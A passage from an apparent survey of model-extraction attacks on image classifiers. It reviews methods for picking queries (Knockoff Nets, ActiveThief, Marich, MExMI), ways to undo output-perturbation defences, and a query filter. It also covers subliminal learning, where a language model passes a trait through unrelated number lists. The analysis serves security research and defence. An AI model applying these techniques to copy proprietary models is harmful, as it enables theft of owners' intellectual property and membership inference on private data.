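The correction for guessing barely changes the result for the bird classifier, where guessing gives 0.5%. Unrelated photographs therefore worked noticeably worse on the medical task than the published figure of 0.82 suggests.

A surrogate's size mattered more than its architecture. Orekondy and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, an older kind of network, using seven surrogate architectures. When used as a surrogate, each of these two networks copied the other about as well as its own kind. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest surrogate, performed worst, and the largest modern ones performed best.

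The researchers also copied a commercial service that returns facial characteristics, using queries that cost only $30. This result provides little evidence about unrelated data, because the service returned nothing for pictures without a face. The researchers therefore sent celebrity portraits from CelebA and faces cropped from OpenImages. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. An attacker has to collect in-domain data to copy a service that rejects irrelevant inputs in this way.

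### How unrelated were the photographs?

Orekondy and colleagues compared the lists of class names by hand to see how many of the victim's classes the public collections happened to contain. They counted a match if two labels meant the same thing, or if the attacker's label was a type of the victim's, such as "Maltese dog" for "dog".

| Victim's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Classes also in OpenImages |
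|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 108 of 256 (42%) | 114 of 256 (44%) |
| Bird species | 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Indoor scenes | 10 of 67 (15%) | 4 of 67 (6%) |
| Retina scans | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The queries to the object classifier were therefore partly in-domain. The 1% figure for birds understates how useful ImageNet was, because it counts only exact species matches. ImageNet has a "hummingbird" class and the victim model had classes for three species of hummingbird, but Orekondy and colleagues counted no match because the general label did not distinguish between the species. However, the attacker did not use ImageNet's labels. A photograph of a hummingbird contains a beak, wings and feathers whatever its label, and the victim's output for it is probably more useful for training a surrogate to classify birds than the output for a photograph of a stool.

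The experiment thus doesn't show that pictures of furniture alone can produce a good bird classifier. Testing that would require removing every bird from ImageNet and repeating the attack. The attack on the retina-scan model, which produced the worst copy, is the best available test of unrelated queries because no ordinary photograph resembles the inside of an eye.

Shared class names are also a poor predictor of how good the copy will be. OpenImages had fewer of the indoor-scene classes than ImageNet but produced a copy that was 3.4 points better. Pictures of single objects may include the lamps, shelves and beds that a classifier uses to recognise a room, though the researchers did not test this. Copies did better on classes in the attacker's collection but still scored above 70% on the missing ones.

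An attacker who picks queries at random gains little from having the victim's own training images in the collection. Orekondy and colleagues pooled the training images of all four victims with both public collections, for a total of 2.2 million images. A random sample of 60,000 would include only about 160 of the 6,000 bird photographs. The resulting copy of the bird classifier was 68.3% accurate, compared with 68.0% when the queries came from ImageNet alone.

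### Repeating the attack

Atli and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers of objects, birds and retina scans, and added victim models for traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They queried the victims with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and again used ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet for both victims and surrogates. In a second experiment, they compared soft labels with hard ones.

| Victim's task | Victim | Main experiment, soft labels | Second experiment, soft labels | Second experiment, hard labels |
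|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina scans | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The main experiment by Atli and colleagues confirms the original results for the object and bird models. Their surrogate of the retina model reached 0.75 times its victim's accuracy, compared with 0.82 in the original paper. They attribute this gap to differences between the outputs of the two retina victims, which were trained on different versions of the data.

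The CIFAR-10 row is the hardest to interpret because the copy was 88.2% accurate with soft labels in the main experiment but 71.1% in the second, and the paper does not explain the difference. With hard labels, the copy in the second experiment was 53.6% accurate, 17.5 points lower than with soft labels in the same experiment. An unreported change in the set-up apparently accounts for about half of the almost 35-point gap between the main experiment's soft-label score and the hard-label score, and the loss of the probabilities accounts for the rest.

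Atli and colleagues conclude that hard labels reduce a copy's accuracy most when the victim has many classes. The bird classifier supports this, since its copy was only a third as accurate with hard labels as with soft labels. With 200 species and few query images that resemble any of them, a single label leaves out most of the information that the full class probabilities could provide. But the number of classes can't fully explain the loss, because the copy of the sign classifier lost less than a point with 43 classes, while the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with only ten. The paper describes the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

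The variety of the queries also mattered. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other victim models instead of ImageNet photographs, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. Retina scans all look alike, so they vary in few of the features that separate birds, signs or vehicles, and an attacker who sends only retina scans can't learn how the victim model responds to the other features.

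Even ImageNet covers some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled few of the 100,000 photographs "deer" or "horse", and the copy was weakest on those two classes. The copy recognised 79% of horses and 95% of cars, while the victim recognised 96% and 97%. An attacker can spot such a shortage by counting how often the victim assigns each label, then look for more pictures that receive the rare ones.

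The attack also did much worse against victim models trained from scratch. Atli and colleagues trained a small sign classifier and a small CIFAR-10 classifier without ImageNet weights, then attacked them with the usual ResNet-34 surrogate.

| Victim | Started from ImageNet weights? | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, ResNet-34 | yes | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Signs, 5 layers | no | 91.5% | 54.5% |
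| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | yes | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | no | 84.5% | 61.4% |

A mismatch in architecture doesn't explain this, since a VGG-16 surrogate with ImageNet weights copied the two ResNet-34 victims fairly well, at 90.1% and 82.9%. A likelier reason is that a network trained on ImageNet responds to ordinary photographs in an orderly way, using features that the attacker's pretrained network shares. A small network trained only on traffic signs probably hasn't learned features for sofas and dogs, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary. The small victims also differed from the others in size and training method, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

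This limits what can be concluded from the original paper, whose four victim models all started from ImageNet weights. Many owners build classifiers that way to save data and computing time, but an attacker who can't inspect the victim can't know in advance whether its owner did.

### A filter for irrelevant queries

Unrelated photographs stand out, so a model's owner can try to refuse them. Atli and colleagues built a filter that classifies each query as inside or outside the victim's task. It extracts features from the image with a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, then passes them to a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier. They trained the classifier on the victim's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs and the victim's test images, which stood in for honest customers' queries.

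| Victim's task | Attack queries caught | Honest queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% |
| Everyday objects | 63% | 56% |

The results were nearly the same when the attacker sent OpenImages photographs, which were not in the filter's training data. The filter also outperformed three existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on most tasks. The best of the three detected 54% of ImageNet queries to the bird classifier at the same rate of false alarms. Because the filter checks each picture separately, an attacker can't evade it by spreading queries over many accounts, as they could with the detector in *PRADA*.

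Even with a rate of 93%, most of the queries the filter flags on a busy service could be honest. If one query in 100 came from an attacker, then out of 10,000 queries to the bird classifier, the filter would catch 93 of the 100 attack queries and also flag 693 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 88% of the flagged pictures would come from honest customers. The owner could hardly ban people on that basis, but could refuse the individual pictures or answer them misleadingly, as with the altered victims described earlier.

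The bird filter would still accept about 7,000 of 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker would lose most of the transfer set, but the remaining photographs would probably include many of those most like the victim's own data, which are the most useful for training the surrogate.

The filter performs little better than guessing on photographs of everyday objects, where the attacker's images look like the customers' images. Atli and colleagues argue that every detector of this kind has the same limit, because in-domain queries look like normal use. Filtering out unrelated data therefore gives a capable attacker a reason to use in-domain data, which also tend to produce better copies.

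### Millions of queries with hard labels

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, got good copies using hard labels without probabilities, although hard labels gave poor results in the replication. They queried the target classifiers with 3,420,662 unlabelled photographs from ImageNet and other public collections. The targets classified facial expressions, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and pedestrian crossings in satellite images. All the networks were VGG-16s that started from pretrained weights.

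The experiment compared three copies of each victim model. The first was trained on general photographs, the second on a smaller set of in-domain images, and the third on the general photographs and then the in-domain images. Another network was trained on the in-domain images with their true labels, without querying the victim.

| Victim's task | Victim | General photographs | In-domain images | Both | In-domain, true labels |
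|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| Nine CIFAR-10 classes | 95.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 92.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on general photographs scored four points higher than the one trained on in-domain images. But the attacker sent far more general photographs, so the result does not contradict the equal-budget experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues.

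In the facial-expression experiment, the in-domain attacker had a budget of 65,660 images, while the attacker using general photographs had 3.4 million. Most of the 65,660 were altered versions of other images, because the researchers enlarged small datasets by making 66 altered versions of each picture, for instance by rotating it or adding noise. The total is exactly 67 times 980, which suggests that the in-domain attacker had only 980 real photographs of faces. Those 980 and their altered versions produced a slightly better copy of the model than the 3.4 million general photographs did.

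The general photographs overlapped with CIFAR-10, since ImageNet includes cats, ships, trucks and many breeds of dog. The attacker therefore probably sent many in-domain pictures, though the number is unknown. This may be why adding the smaller in-domain set made no difference on CIFAR-10, although it raised the accuracy of the copied facial-expression model by more than four points.

The last column shows that, with the same in-domain images, the victim's hard labels gave better copies than the true labels on all three tasks, by almost eight points on CIFAR-10. This is some evidence against viewing the victim as a mere labelling oracle. On CIFAR-10 and the pedestrian crossings, the victim had trained on data from the same source as the test images, while the in-domain images came from elsewhere, so its labels may have passed some of that advantage to the copies. The facial-expression victim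 had no such advantage, because its training images and the test faces came from different collections, and its labels improved on the true labels by less than a point.

The attack shows that using many queries can make up for having only hard labels. Its CIFAR-10 copy reached 94.0%, compared with 53.6% for the hard-label copy by Atli and colleagues, but it used 34 times as many queries and had one class fewer to learn. At Amazon's current prices, 3.4 million queries would cost about $2,900, more than the $2,400 that Shafran and colleagues allow for labelling all of CIFAR-10.

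Correia-Silva and colleagues copied Microsoft's Azure Emotion service, which recognises facial expressions, using either general photographs or in-domain images. Labels for the general photographs cost $342.07 and took almost four days to collect, while labels for the 65,660 in-domain images cost $6.57 and took less than two hours. The cheaper labels also produced the more accurate copy, which scored 35.4% on the test faces, compared with 34.1% for the other copy and 35.1% for the service itself. Matching such a low score is weak evidence of a good copy, since guessing among seven expressions gives 14%, and two models can both be wrong most of the time without making the same mistakes. The paper does not report fidelity.

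### Stealing an encoder

Some services return features instead of class probabilities. These services run an encoder, which turns a picture $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, a long list of numbers that customers use to build their own classifiers. This gives an attacker more information than a soft label, because the victim model returns $\phi(x)$ itself for any picture.

The choice of query data matters here too, but the terminology changes again. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes CIFAR-100 as in-distribution and photographs of house numbers as out-of-distribution for a victim encoder trained on CIFAR-10. Most researchers would call both out-of-distribution, since CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10. The distinction is still useful, because Truong and colleagues got a much better copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by querying it with CIFAR-100 than with house numbers.

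Owners can protect an encoder by altering its answers, for example by rounding the numbers, setting all but the largest to zero or adding carefully chosen noise. In one case that Ren and colleagues cite, such a defence cut the accuracy of classifiers built on the stolen encoder from 78.12% to 42.07%. Their attack tries to undo the alteration, and uses public datasets to learn how:

1. The attacker trains several encoders on public datasets.
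2. The attacker applies each known defence to these encoders and collects their answers with and without it.
3. For each defence, the attacker trains one network to recognise altered answers and another to restore the original ones.
4. The attacker queries the victim, identifies the defence, restores the answers and trains the surrogate on them.

The recognising networks identified the defence with over 99% accuracy, and the restored answers improved the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63%. The attacker can use the same public images to query the victim model and to practise cleaning up its answers. The method assumes that the attacker can reproduce the owner's defence, although Ren and colleagues report that it also worked against some defences missing from the attacker's list.

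### What noise can transmit

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on what it has learned through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which they gave a handwritten-digit classifier three extra outputs in addition to the usual ten and trained it on MNIST. They then trained a student to match only the three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. The student classified more than 50% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

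The student does not need to see any digits during this training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses 60,000 images of random noise, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses noise and 20 extra outputs. The student starts from exactly the weights that the teacher had before training, a great advantage that most people who steal models don't have.

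A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights after training, so $\Delta$ contains everything the teacher has learned. Let $J$ be a table of how fast each output changes with each weight, for some input. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

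$$\eta J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The second expression is positive when the step points broadly in the direction the teacher moved, and it can't be negative, whatever the input. Suppose there are two weights and one output, with $\Delta=(3,1)$ and $J=(1,-1)$. The step is then proportional to $(2,-2)$. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the first moves the right way and outweighs it, since $3\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 2 = 4$.

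If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs also depends on the two starting points, so the step does not necessarily follow $\Delta$. This is consistent with the result of Papernot and colleagues, who failed to train a surrogate on a victim model's outputs for random noise.

Attackers often share part of the victim's starting point, because many owners begin with the same public ImageNet weights. The replication by Atli and colleagues suggests that the choice of queries still matters in that case. Their retina-scan queries failed even though victim and surrogate were both ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. The match was incomplete, since each network gets a new output layer for its task, and fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the calculation assumes. The VGG-16 surrogate copied a ResNet-34 victim well without sharing any of its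 weights. Similar features seem to help these attacks more than identical starting weights do.

The effect easily disappears in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They used LoRA to train a student, which began as the same model, on 10,000 of these lists, then asked it for its favourite animal. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank.

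In one series, where the animal was the wolf, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and only 22.0% after training at rank 256. When the researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions that had preceded every training example), the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights.

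The digit classifiers behave differently from the language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that the classifiers learn from the extra outputs when training adjusts all the weights, but their accuracy stays close to 10% when training adjusts only the constants added at each layer. An explanation that fits the language models may therefore not fit the classifiers. The digit student also acquired a skill, which is what a thief would want, while the language-model students acquired only a preference for an animal.

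## Selecting which inputs from a pool to send

Most pictures in a random sample from a large public collection have little to do with the victim's task, so an attacker limited to a few thousand queries would like to find the useful ones first. Active learning, which Oliynyk and colleagues tried on generated images, uses the current surrogate to look for them. Researchers developed it to reduce the cost of human labelling, and it suits an attacker because running the surrogate on the whole pool uses no queries.

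### The loop and three scores

The procedure has four steps.

1. The attacker draws a random starting batch from the pool and queries the victim with it.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on all the answers collected so far.
3. The attacker runs the surrogate on the rest of the pool and gives each input a score.
4. The attacker queries the victim with the best-scoring inputs and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out.

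Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran this loop for ten rounds in *ACTIVETHIEF*. An attacker with 10,000 queries used 2,000 on images for checking the surrogate, 1,000 on the starting batch and 700 in each round.

The simplest score is the entropy of the surrogate's prediction, which is high when the surrogate is unsure:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(x)_k \log S(x)_k$$

Suppose the surrogate gives image A probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for deer, and gives image B 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms,

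$$H(A) = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 \approx 0.94, \qquad H(B) = 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 \approx 0.39.$$

The attacker sends A. The highest possible entropy with three classes is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

Entropy scores each image separately, so the attacker may send a hundred near-identical photographs of one puzzling dog. The k-center method avoids this by looking for images unlike those already sent. If $Q$ is the set of queried images and $U$ the rest of the pool, the next query is

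$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x\in U}\; \min_{z\in Q}\; \|S(x)-S(z)\|^2,$$

the image whose predicted probabilities lie farthest from those of its nearest queried neighbour. The attacker adds it to $Q$ and repeats the search until the batch is full. Once one of the hundred dogs is in $Q$, the others have a distance close to zero.

A third score measures how little an image has to change before the surrogate's label changes:

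$$\alpha(x) = \min_{r}\,\|r\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x+r)\neq s(x)$$

The attacker sends the images closest to the surrogate's decision boundary, which are those that need the smallest change for the surrogate to classify them differently. Computing the size of that change exactly is hard when the surrogate is a neural network, so Pal and colleagues estimated it with DeepFool, an algorithm for making adversarial examples. The attacker uses the altered image only for this measurement and sends the original.

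Closeness to the boundary and entropy can rank images differently. An image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 lies exactly on the boundary between cat and dog, but its entropy is 0.69, lower than that of image A.

### ActiveThief with an ImageNet pool

Pal and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. The pool contained 120,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution. The victims returned hard labels, and each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim. The table gives fidelity on CIFAR-10. In the last method, the attacker shortlists images near the decision boundary and then applies k-center to the shortlist.

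| Queries | Random | Entropy | k-center | Boundary | Boundary, then k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63.75% | 63.36% | 64.20% | 62.49% | 61.52% |
| 15,000 | 68.93% | 69.45% | 70.95% | 68.37% | 71.14% |
| 20,000 | 71.38% | 72.99% | 72.97% | 71.52% | 73.47% |
| 25,000 | 75.33% | 74.22% | 74.71% | 77.41% | 74.23% |
| 30,000 | 76.82% | 76.75% | 78.26% | 77.00% | 78.36% |

Pal and colleagues point out that random choice never beat all the other methods on any dataset. This is a weak test, because an attacker has to commit to one method in advance. Random choice beat three of the four methods at both 10,000 and 25,000 queries. An attacker who always used k-center would have gained about one point on average over the five budgets, and it gained 1.2 points on digits and 3.3 on traffic signs.

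Differences of a point or two may also be noise, since the paper gives one figure per setting without a margin of error. Against a film review classifier, the fidelity of the random attack fell from 78.79% to 74.70% as the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries. Extra data should not lower fidelity, so chance can evidently move a score by about four points.

Other changes to the attack mattered far more than the choice of method. Switching from hard to soft labels raised the best 10,000-query result on CIFAR-10 from 64.20% to 77.29%, slightly above the result for 30,000 random queries with hard labels. Sending the entire pool gave 84.99%, over six points more than the best attack with 30,000 queries. Pal and colleagues describe the copies made with up to 30% of the pool as comparable to those made with all of it, which is true for digits but not for photographs or traffic signs.

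Selecting inputs did little to help attackers who want adversarial examples either. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made with the surrogate trained on randomly chosen inputs fooled the victim 85.76% of the time, more often than those made with a surrogate trained on any selected set. A selection method helped substantially only on digits, where it raised the rate from 49.77% to 59.55%.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues also replaced the photographs with 100,000 images of random noise (*Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*, 2020). Fidelity on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.62%, about the level of guessing. The victim labelled 98.4% of the noise images "frog" and practically none of them "cat", "horse" or "truck", so no scoring method could have found examples of those three classes in the pool.

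### Learning which classes to send

The adaptive version of Knockoff Nets chooses which kinds of image to send instead of scoring every image in the pool. It needs a labelled pool, such as ImageNet, though Orekondy and colleagues suggest that an attacker could group unlabelled images automatically. The labels need not be related to the victim's classes.

The attacker keeps a number $H(z)$ for each category $z$ and picks categories with probability

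$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}}.$$

After sending images from category $z$, the attacker computes a reward $r$ and compares it with the recent average $\bar r$. The updates are

$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + a\,(r-\bar r)\,(1-\pi(z)), \qquad H(z') \leftarrow H(z') - a\,(r-\bar r)\,\pi(z') \;\text{ for } z'\neq z,$$

where the step size $a$ is one divided by the number of times the attacker has picked $z$. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second update, but the standard form of this algorithm, the gradient bandit, has a minus.)

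For example, suppose each of three categories has a probability of one third. The attacker picks finches for the first time and gets a reward 0.6 above average. The number for finches rises by $0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$, and the other two fall by 0.2. The probability of picking finches next time is 48%.

The reward is the sum of three terms. The first is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, which tends to be large for images like those the victim was trained on. The second rewards a recent increase in the probability of any class, which discourages the attacker from repeatedly sending images with the same label. The third is the surrogate's loss, which is high where the surrogate fails to match the victim. Unlike entropy sampling, the first term favours images on which the victim is confident. An attacker with a mostly irrelevant pool has to find images of the victim's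 subject before looking for hard cases among them.

Adaptive selection seems to have worked when the pool contained relevant images, judging by the categories the attack learned to favour. Orekondy and colleagues found that, with an ImageNet pool, the attack favoured goldfinches, house finches and juncos against the bird classifier, and libraries, pool tables and cribs against the classifier of indoor scenes. Against the retina-scan classifier, the favoured categories included spaghetti carbonara, manhole covers and electric fans. The retina-scan classifier gave confident predictions for every kind of image, so the first reward provided no useful signal, and the adaptive attack improved the copy little or not at all.

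Orekondy and colleagues claim better copies and more efficient use of queries only "in certain settings". One such setting was the combined pool, which included the victims' own training images. There, the attacker targeting the bird classifier first sent mostly the victim's training photographs, then sent images of ostriches and jaguars when these ran out. Arranging the categories in a tree, with 30 broad groups above the 1,000 ImageNet categories, also helped. With the combined pool, the attacker using the tree needed half as many queries to reach 50% accuracy on birds as when choosing from a flat list.

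Researchers still use the method. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* used it with a loss-based reward. However, the data came from the victim's own distribution, so there were no irrelevant inputs to avoid.

### Marich and small public samples

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, derived a selection method from a stated goal instead of borrowing a score. They wanted the surrogate's answers to share as much information as possible with the victim's, and to follow the same distribution. They showed that an attacker can pursue both aims by raising a single quantity,

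$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\,H(S(x)) - \ell(v(x), S(x))\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the victim's label and the surrogate's prediction. $F$ is high when the surrogate's predictions have high entropy and still match the victim's.

In each round, the attacker narrows the pool in three stages:

1. The attacker keeps the images with the highest entropy.
2. The attacker computes how the entropy of each would change with its pixels, groups the images by these gradients and keeps a varied subset.
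3. The attacker finds the past queries on which surrogate and victim disagree most, and sends the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

The last stage relies on past queries because the attacker can't measure disagreement on an image before getting its label. This stage also departs from the formula because $F$, read literally, favours queries on which the models already agree, whereas the attacker here looks for disagreement so that further training can remove it.

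Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice and four standard active-learning methods at equal budgets. All victims returned hard labels.

| Victim | Pool | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Marich | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.82% | 73.98% | 52.60% |
| Digits, logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 90.82% | 81.06% | 77.93% |
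| Digits, neural network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 94.83% | 86.83% | 82.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet | 8,429 | 91.82% | 56.11% | 40.66% |
| BBC news topics, BERT | Other news articles | 1,070 | 98.65% | 87.01% | 76.41% |

The paper's main claim is that the copies reach about 60–95% of the victim's accuracy with roughly 1,000 to 8,500 queries, but the figures in its results table give a range of 61–92%. The 95% comes from the text, which reports 86.83% for the digit classifier attacked with CIFAR-10 photographs, while the table reports 81.06%. The text and table also differ on the news classifier, for which the text reports 474 queries and 85.45% accuracy.

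These are the largest gains from a selection method in this literature, between 3 and 21 points over the best alternative. They are less likely to be noise than ActiveThief's gains, because Karmakar and Basu plot averages over ten runs. But the CIFAR-10 copy was still poor. In the equal-budget experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, a surrogate without pretrained weights reached 62.9% with 5,000 in-domain photographs chosen at random. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but an attacker would probably have done better by collecting in-domain photographs than by choosing carefully among 8,429 out-of-domain images.

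A pool that looks less like the task sometimes produces a better copy. Photographs of animals and vehicles gave a better copy of the simpler digit classifier, a logistic regression, than handwritten letters did, with about half as many queries. A logistic regression has flat boundaries between classes, so inputs from anywhere can help locate them, and photographs probably vary in more ways than letters do.

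### Guessing which images the victim trained on

*MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined the same loop with membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given example was in a model's training set. Membership inference works because models tend to give more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. To learn to recognise the difference, the attacker trains a stand-in model on known images and compares its outputs on those images with its outputs on others.

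MExMI uses these guesses twice in each round. After querying the victim, the attacker gives likely training images five times the weight of the others in the surrogate's loss. Before the next round, the attacker runs the surrogate on the remaining pool, discards images that do not look like training data, and uses one of ActiveThief's scores to choose among the rest. Neither step needs extra queries. After the last round, the attacker can train the surrogate on likely training images that were never sent to the victim.

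The attack reached 94.07% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 16,000 queries, against a victim that returned soft labels and had the surrogate's architecture. The pool, however, contained all 50,000 of the victim's training images, mixed with 100,000 from ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues repeated the attack with a pool of the same size but no training images:

| Attack, 16,000 queries | No training images in pool | One third training images |
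|---|---|---|
| ActiveThief, boundary score | 76.30% | 82.93% |
| With both membership filters | 77.40% | 90.14% |
| With filters and training on unsent images | 79.11% | 94.07% |

This table comes closest to separating the effect of the pool from the effect of the filters. Improving the pool alone added 6.6 points, and adding the filters alone added 1.1. Doing both added 13.8, so the filters added about seven points when the pool contained useful inputs to select. The final step accounts for another 3.9 points of the 94.07%.

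The paper reports an improvement of 11.14 points over ActiveThief, the best earlier attack, but that figure compares the two attacks when both select inputs by boundary score, which gave ActiveThief its worst result. With k-center selection, ActiveThief reached 86.26%, which reduces the gain to 7.8 points.

The filters may have been recognising CIFAR-10-like pictures rather than detecting membership, because every training image in the pool came from CIFAR-10 and every other image from ImageNet. A separate test by Xiao and colleagues suggests that membership matters little. They trained a victim on half of the CIFAR-10 training set and attacked it with ActiveThief. A pool made from the other half gave 90.32% fidelity, and a pool of the exact training images gave 92.30%. An attacker might therefore get most of MExMI's benefit from a pool in which a third of the images came from the victim's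 domain but not from its training set, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

### How far selection can compensate for a poor pool

A short calculation shows why the value of selection depends on the pool. Let $u$ be the share of useful images in a large pool. Suppose a method accepts a share $t$ of the useful images and a share $f$ of the others. The share of useful images among those the attacker sends is then

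$$\frac{u\,t}{u\,t + (1-u)\,f}.$$

The table compares random choice with two selection methods. The weak method accepts 55% of useful images and 45% of others, while the good one accepts 80% of useful images and 10% of others.

| Useful images in the pool | Random | Weak method | Good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 38% | 80% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good method makes a mixed pool almost as useful as a clean one. If 99% of the pool is irrelevant, the method multiplies the number of useful queries by seven, but over 90% of queries still use irrelevant images. An attacker with a very large pool could do better by applying a stricter test, as long as the pool contains enough useful images to fill the query budget. The zeros in the last row are too low because real images vary in how useful they are, and a surrogate can learn something about birds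 even from a picture of a stool, although the noise experiment in ActiveThief came close to zero.

The same table helps explain why selection often fails at very small budgets. All these scores depend at least partly on the surrogate, and a surrogate trained on a few hundred answers may be no better than the weak method. In ActiveThief's smallest attacks, the first scores came from a surrogate trained on 1,000 images. The best method beat random choice by half a point on CIFAR-10, where the finished copies were only about 64% faithful, by five points on traffic signs, and by four on digits, where random queries already gave 91.64%. Oliynyk and colleagues saw similar failures when they selected among generated images.

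Selecting inputs by a bad score can work worse than choosing at random because it makes the sample less representative. If an early surrogate is uncertain about all blurred pictures, an attacker who selects by entropy will send blurred pictures and learn little about clear ones. For example, MExMI's first filter lowered fidelity from 76.30% to 74.23% when used alone on the pool without training images. Xiao and colleagues think it discarded so much of the pool that too little remained to choose from.

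The number of queries needed depends on the task. Marich gained 21 points with 1,863 queries when the victim was a logistic regression, which a surrogate can begin to imitate from few examples. Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on attackers who hold 0% to 5% of the original data, because a larger share makes it hard to tell how much the attack itself contributes.

### Choosing among altered records

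An attacker without a large pool can make one from a few real examples and then select from it. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) combined Marich's three stages with synthetic records to attack victims that returned only hard labels, with the aim of membership inference. Existing attacks of this kind need about 10,000 queries to test one person, so an attacker who wants to test many people may save queries by copying the victim once and testing on the copy.

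The attacker starts with about a tenth as many real records as the victim's training set contains. In each round, the attacker makes four copies of every record and flips each yes-or-no attribute with a small probability. The Location dataset has 446 attributes, so with a flip probability of 10%, an altered copy differs from its original in about 45 of them. The attacker then selects altered copies by entropy, variety and closeness to past disagreements, queries the victim with them and retrains the surrogate.

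| Dataset | Real records | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 150 | 47.4% | 76.9% | 91.3% | – |
| Purchase | 1,000 | – | 59.2% | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| Texas Hospital | 1,000 | – | 54.8% | 78.0% | 88.6% |

The figures measure fidelity. The copies became good only after the attacker had sent hundreds of altered records for each real one. The membership tests needed similar numbers of queries. On Purchase, they were right 68.0% of the time with the 100,000-query copy and 85.0% with the million-query copy, about the same as when Oksuz and colleagues tested the victim directly. A million queries would be enough to test only 100 people directly, so copying takes fewer queries for an attacker with a longer list. The experiments varied the number of queries but not the selection method, so they do not show how many queries the selection saved.

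## Using unlabelled samples that are never sent to the victim

However carefully attackers select queries, they never send most of the pool to the victim. An attacker with 50,000 photographs and a budget of 250 queries gets labels for one photograph in 200. Semi-supervised learning lets the surrogate train on the other 49,750 as well. The surrogate learns what the classes are from the few images with the victim's labels, and learns from the rest how images of that kind vary. This takes more computing time but no more queries. MExMI used a simple form of this in its final step, which trained on images that the attacker had not sent.

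### What an unlabelled image can teach

Suppose each picture is a single number, with cats between 0 and 4 and dogs between 6 and 10. The attacker sends two pictures, at 0 and 6, and the victim labels them "cat" and "dog". From these two labels alone, the surrogate might put its boundary halfway, at 3, and mislabel every cat between 3 and 4. The attacker's unlabelled pictures show the gap between 4 and 6. A boundary inside that gap fits both labels and mislabels no cats.

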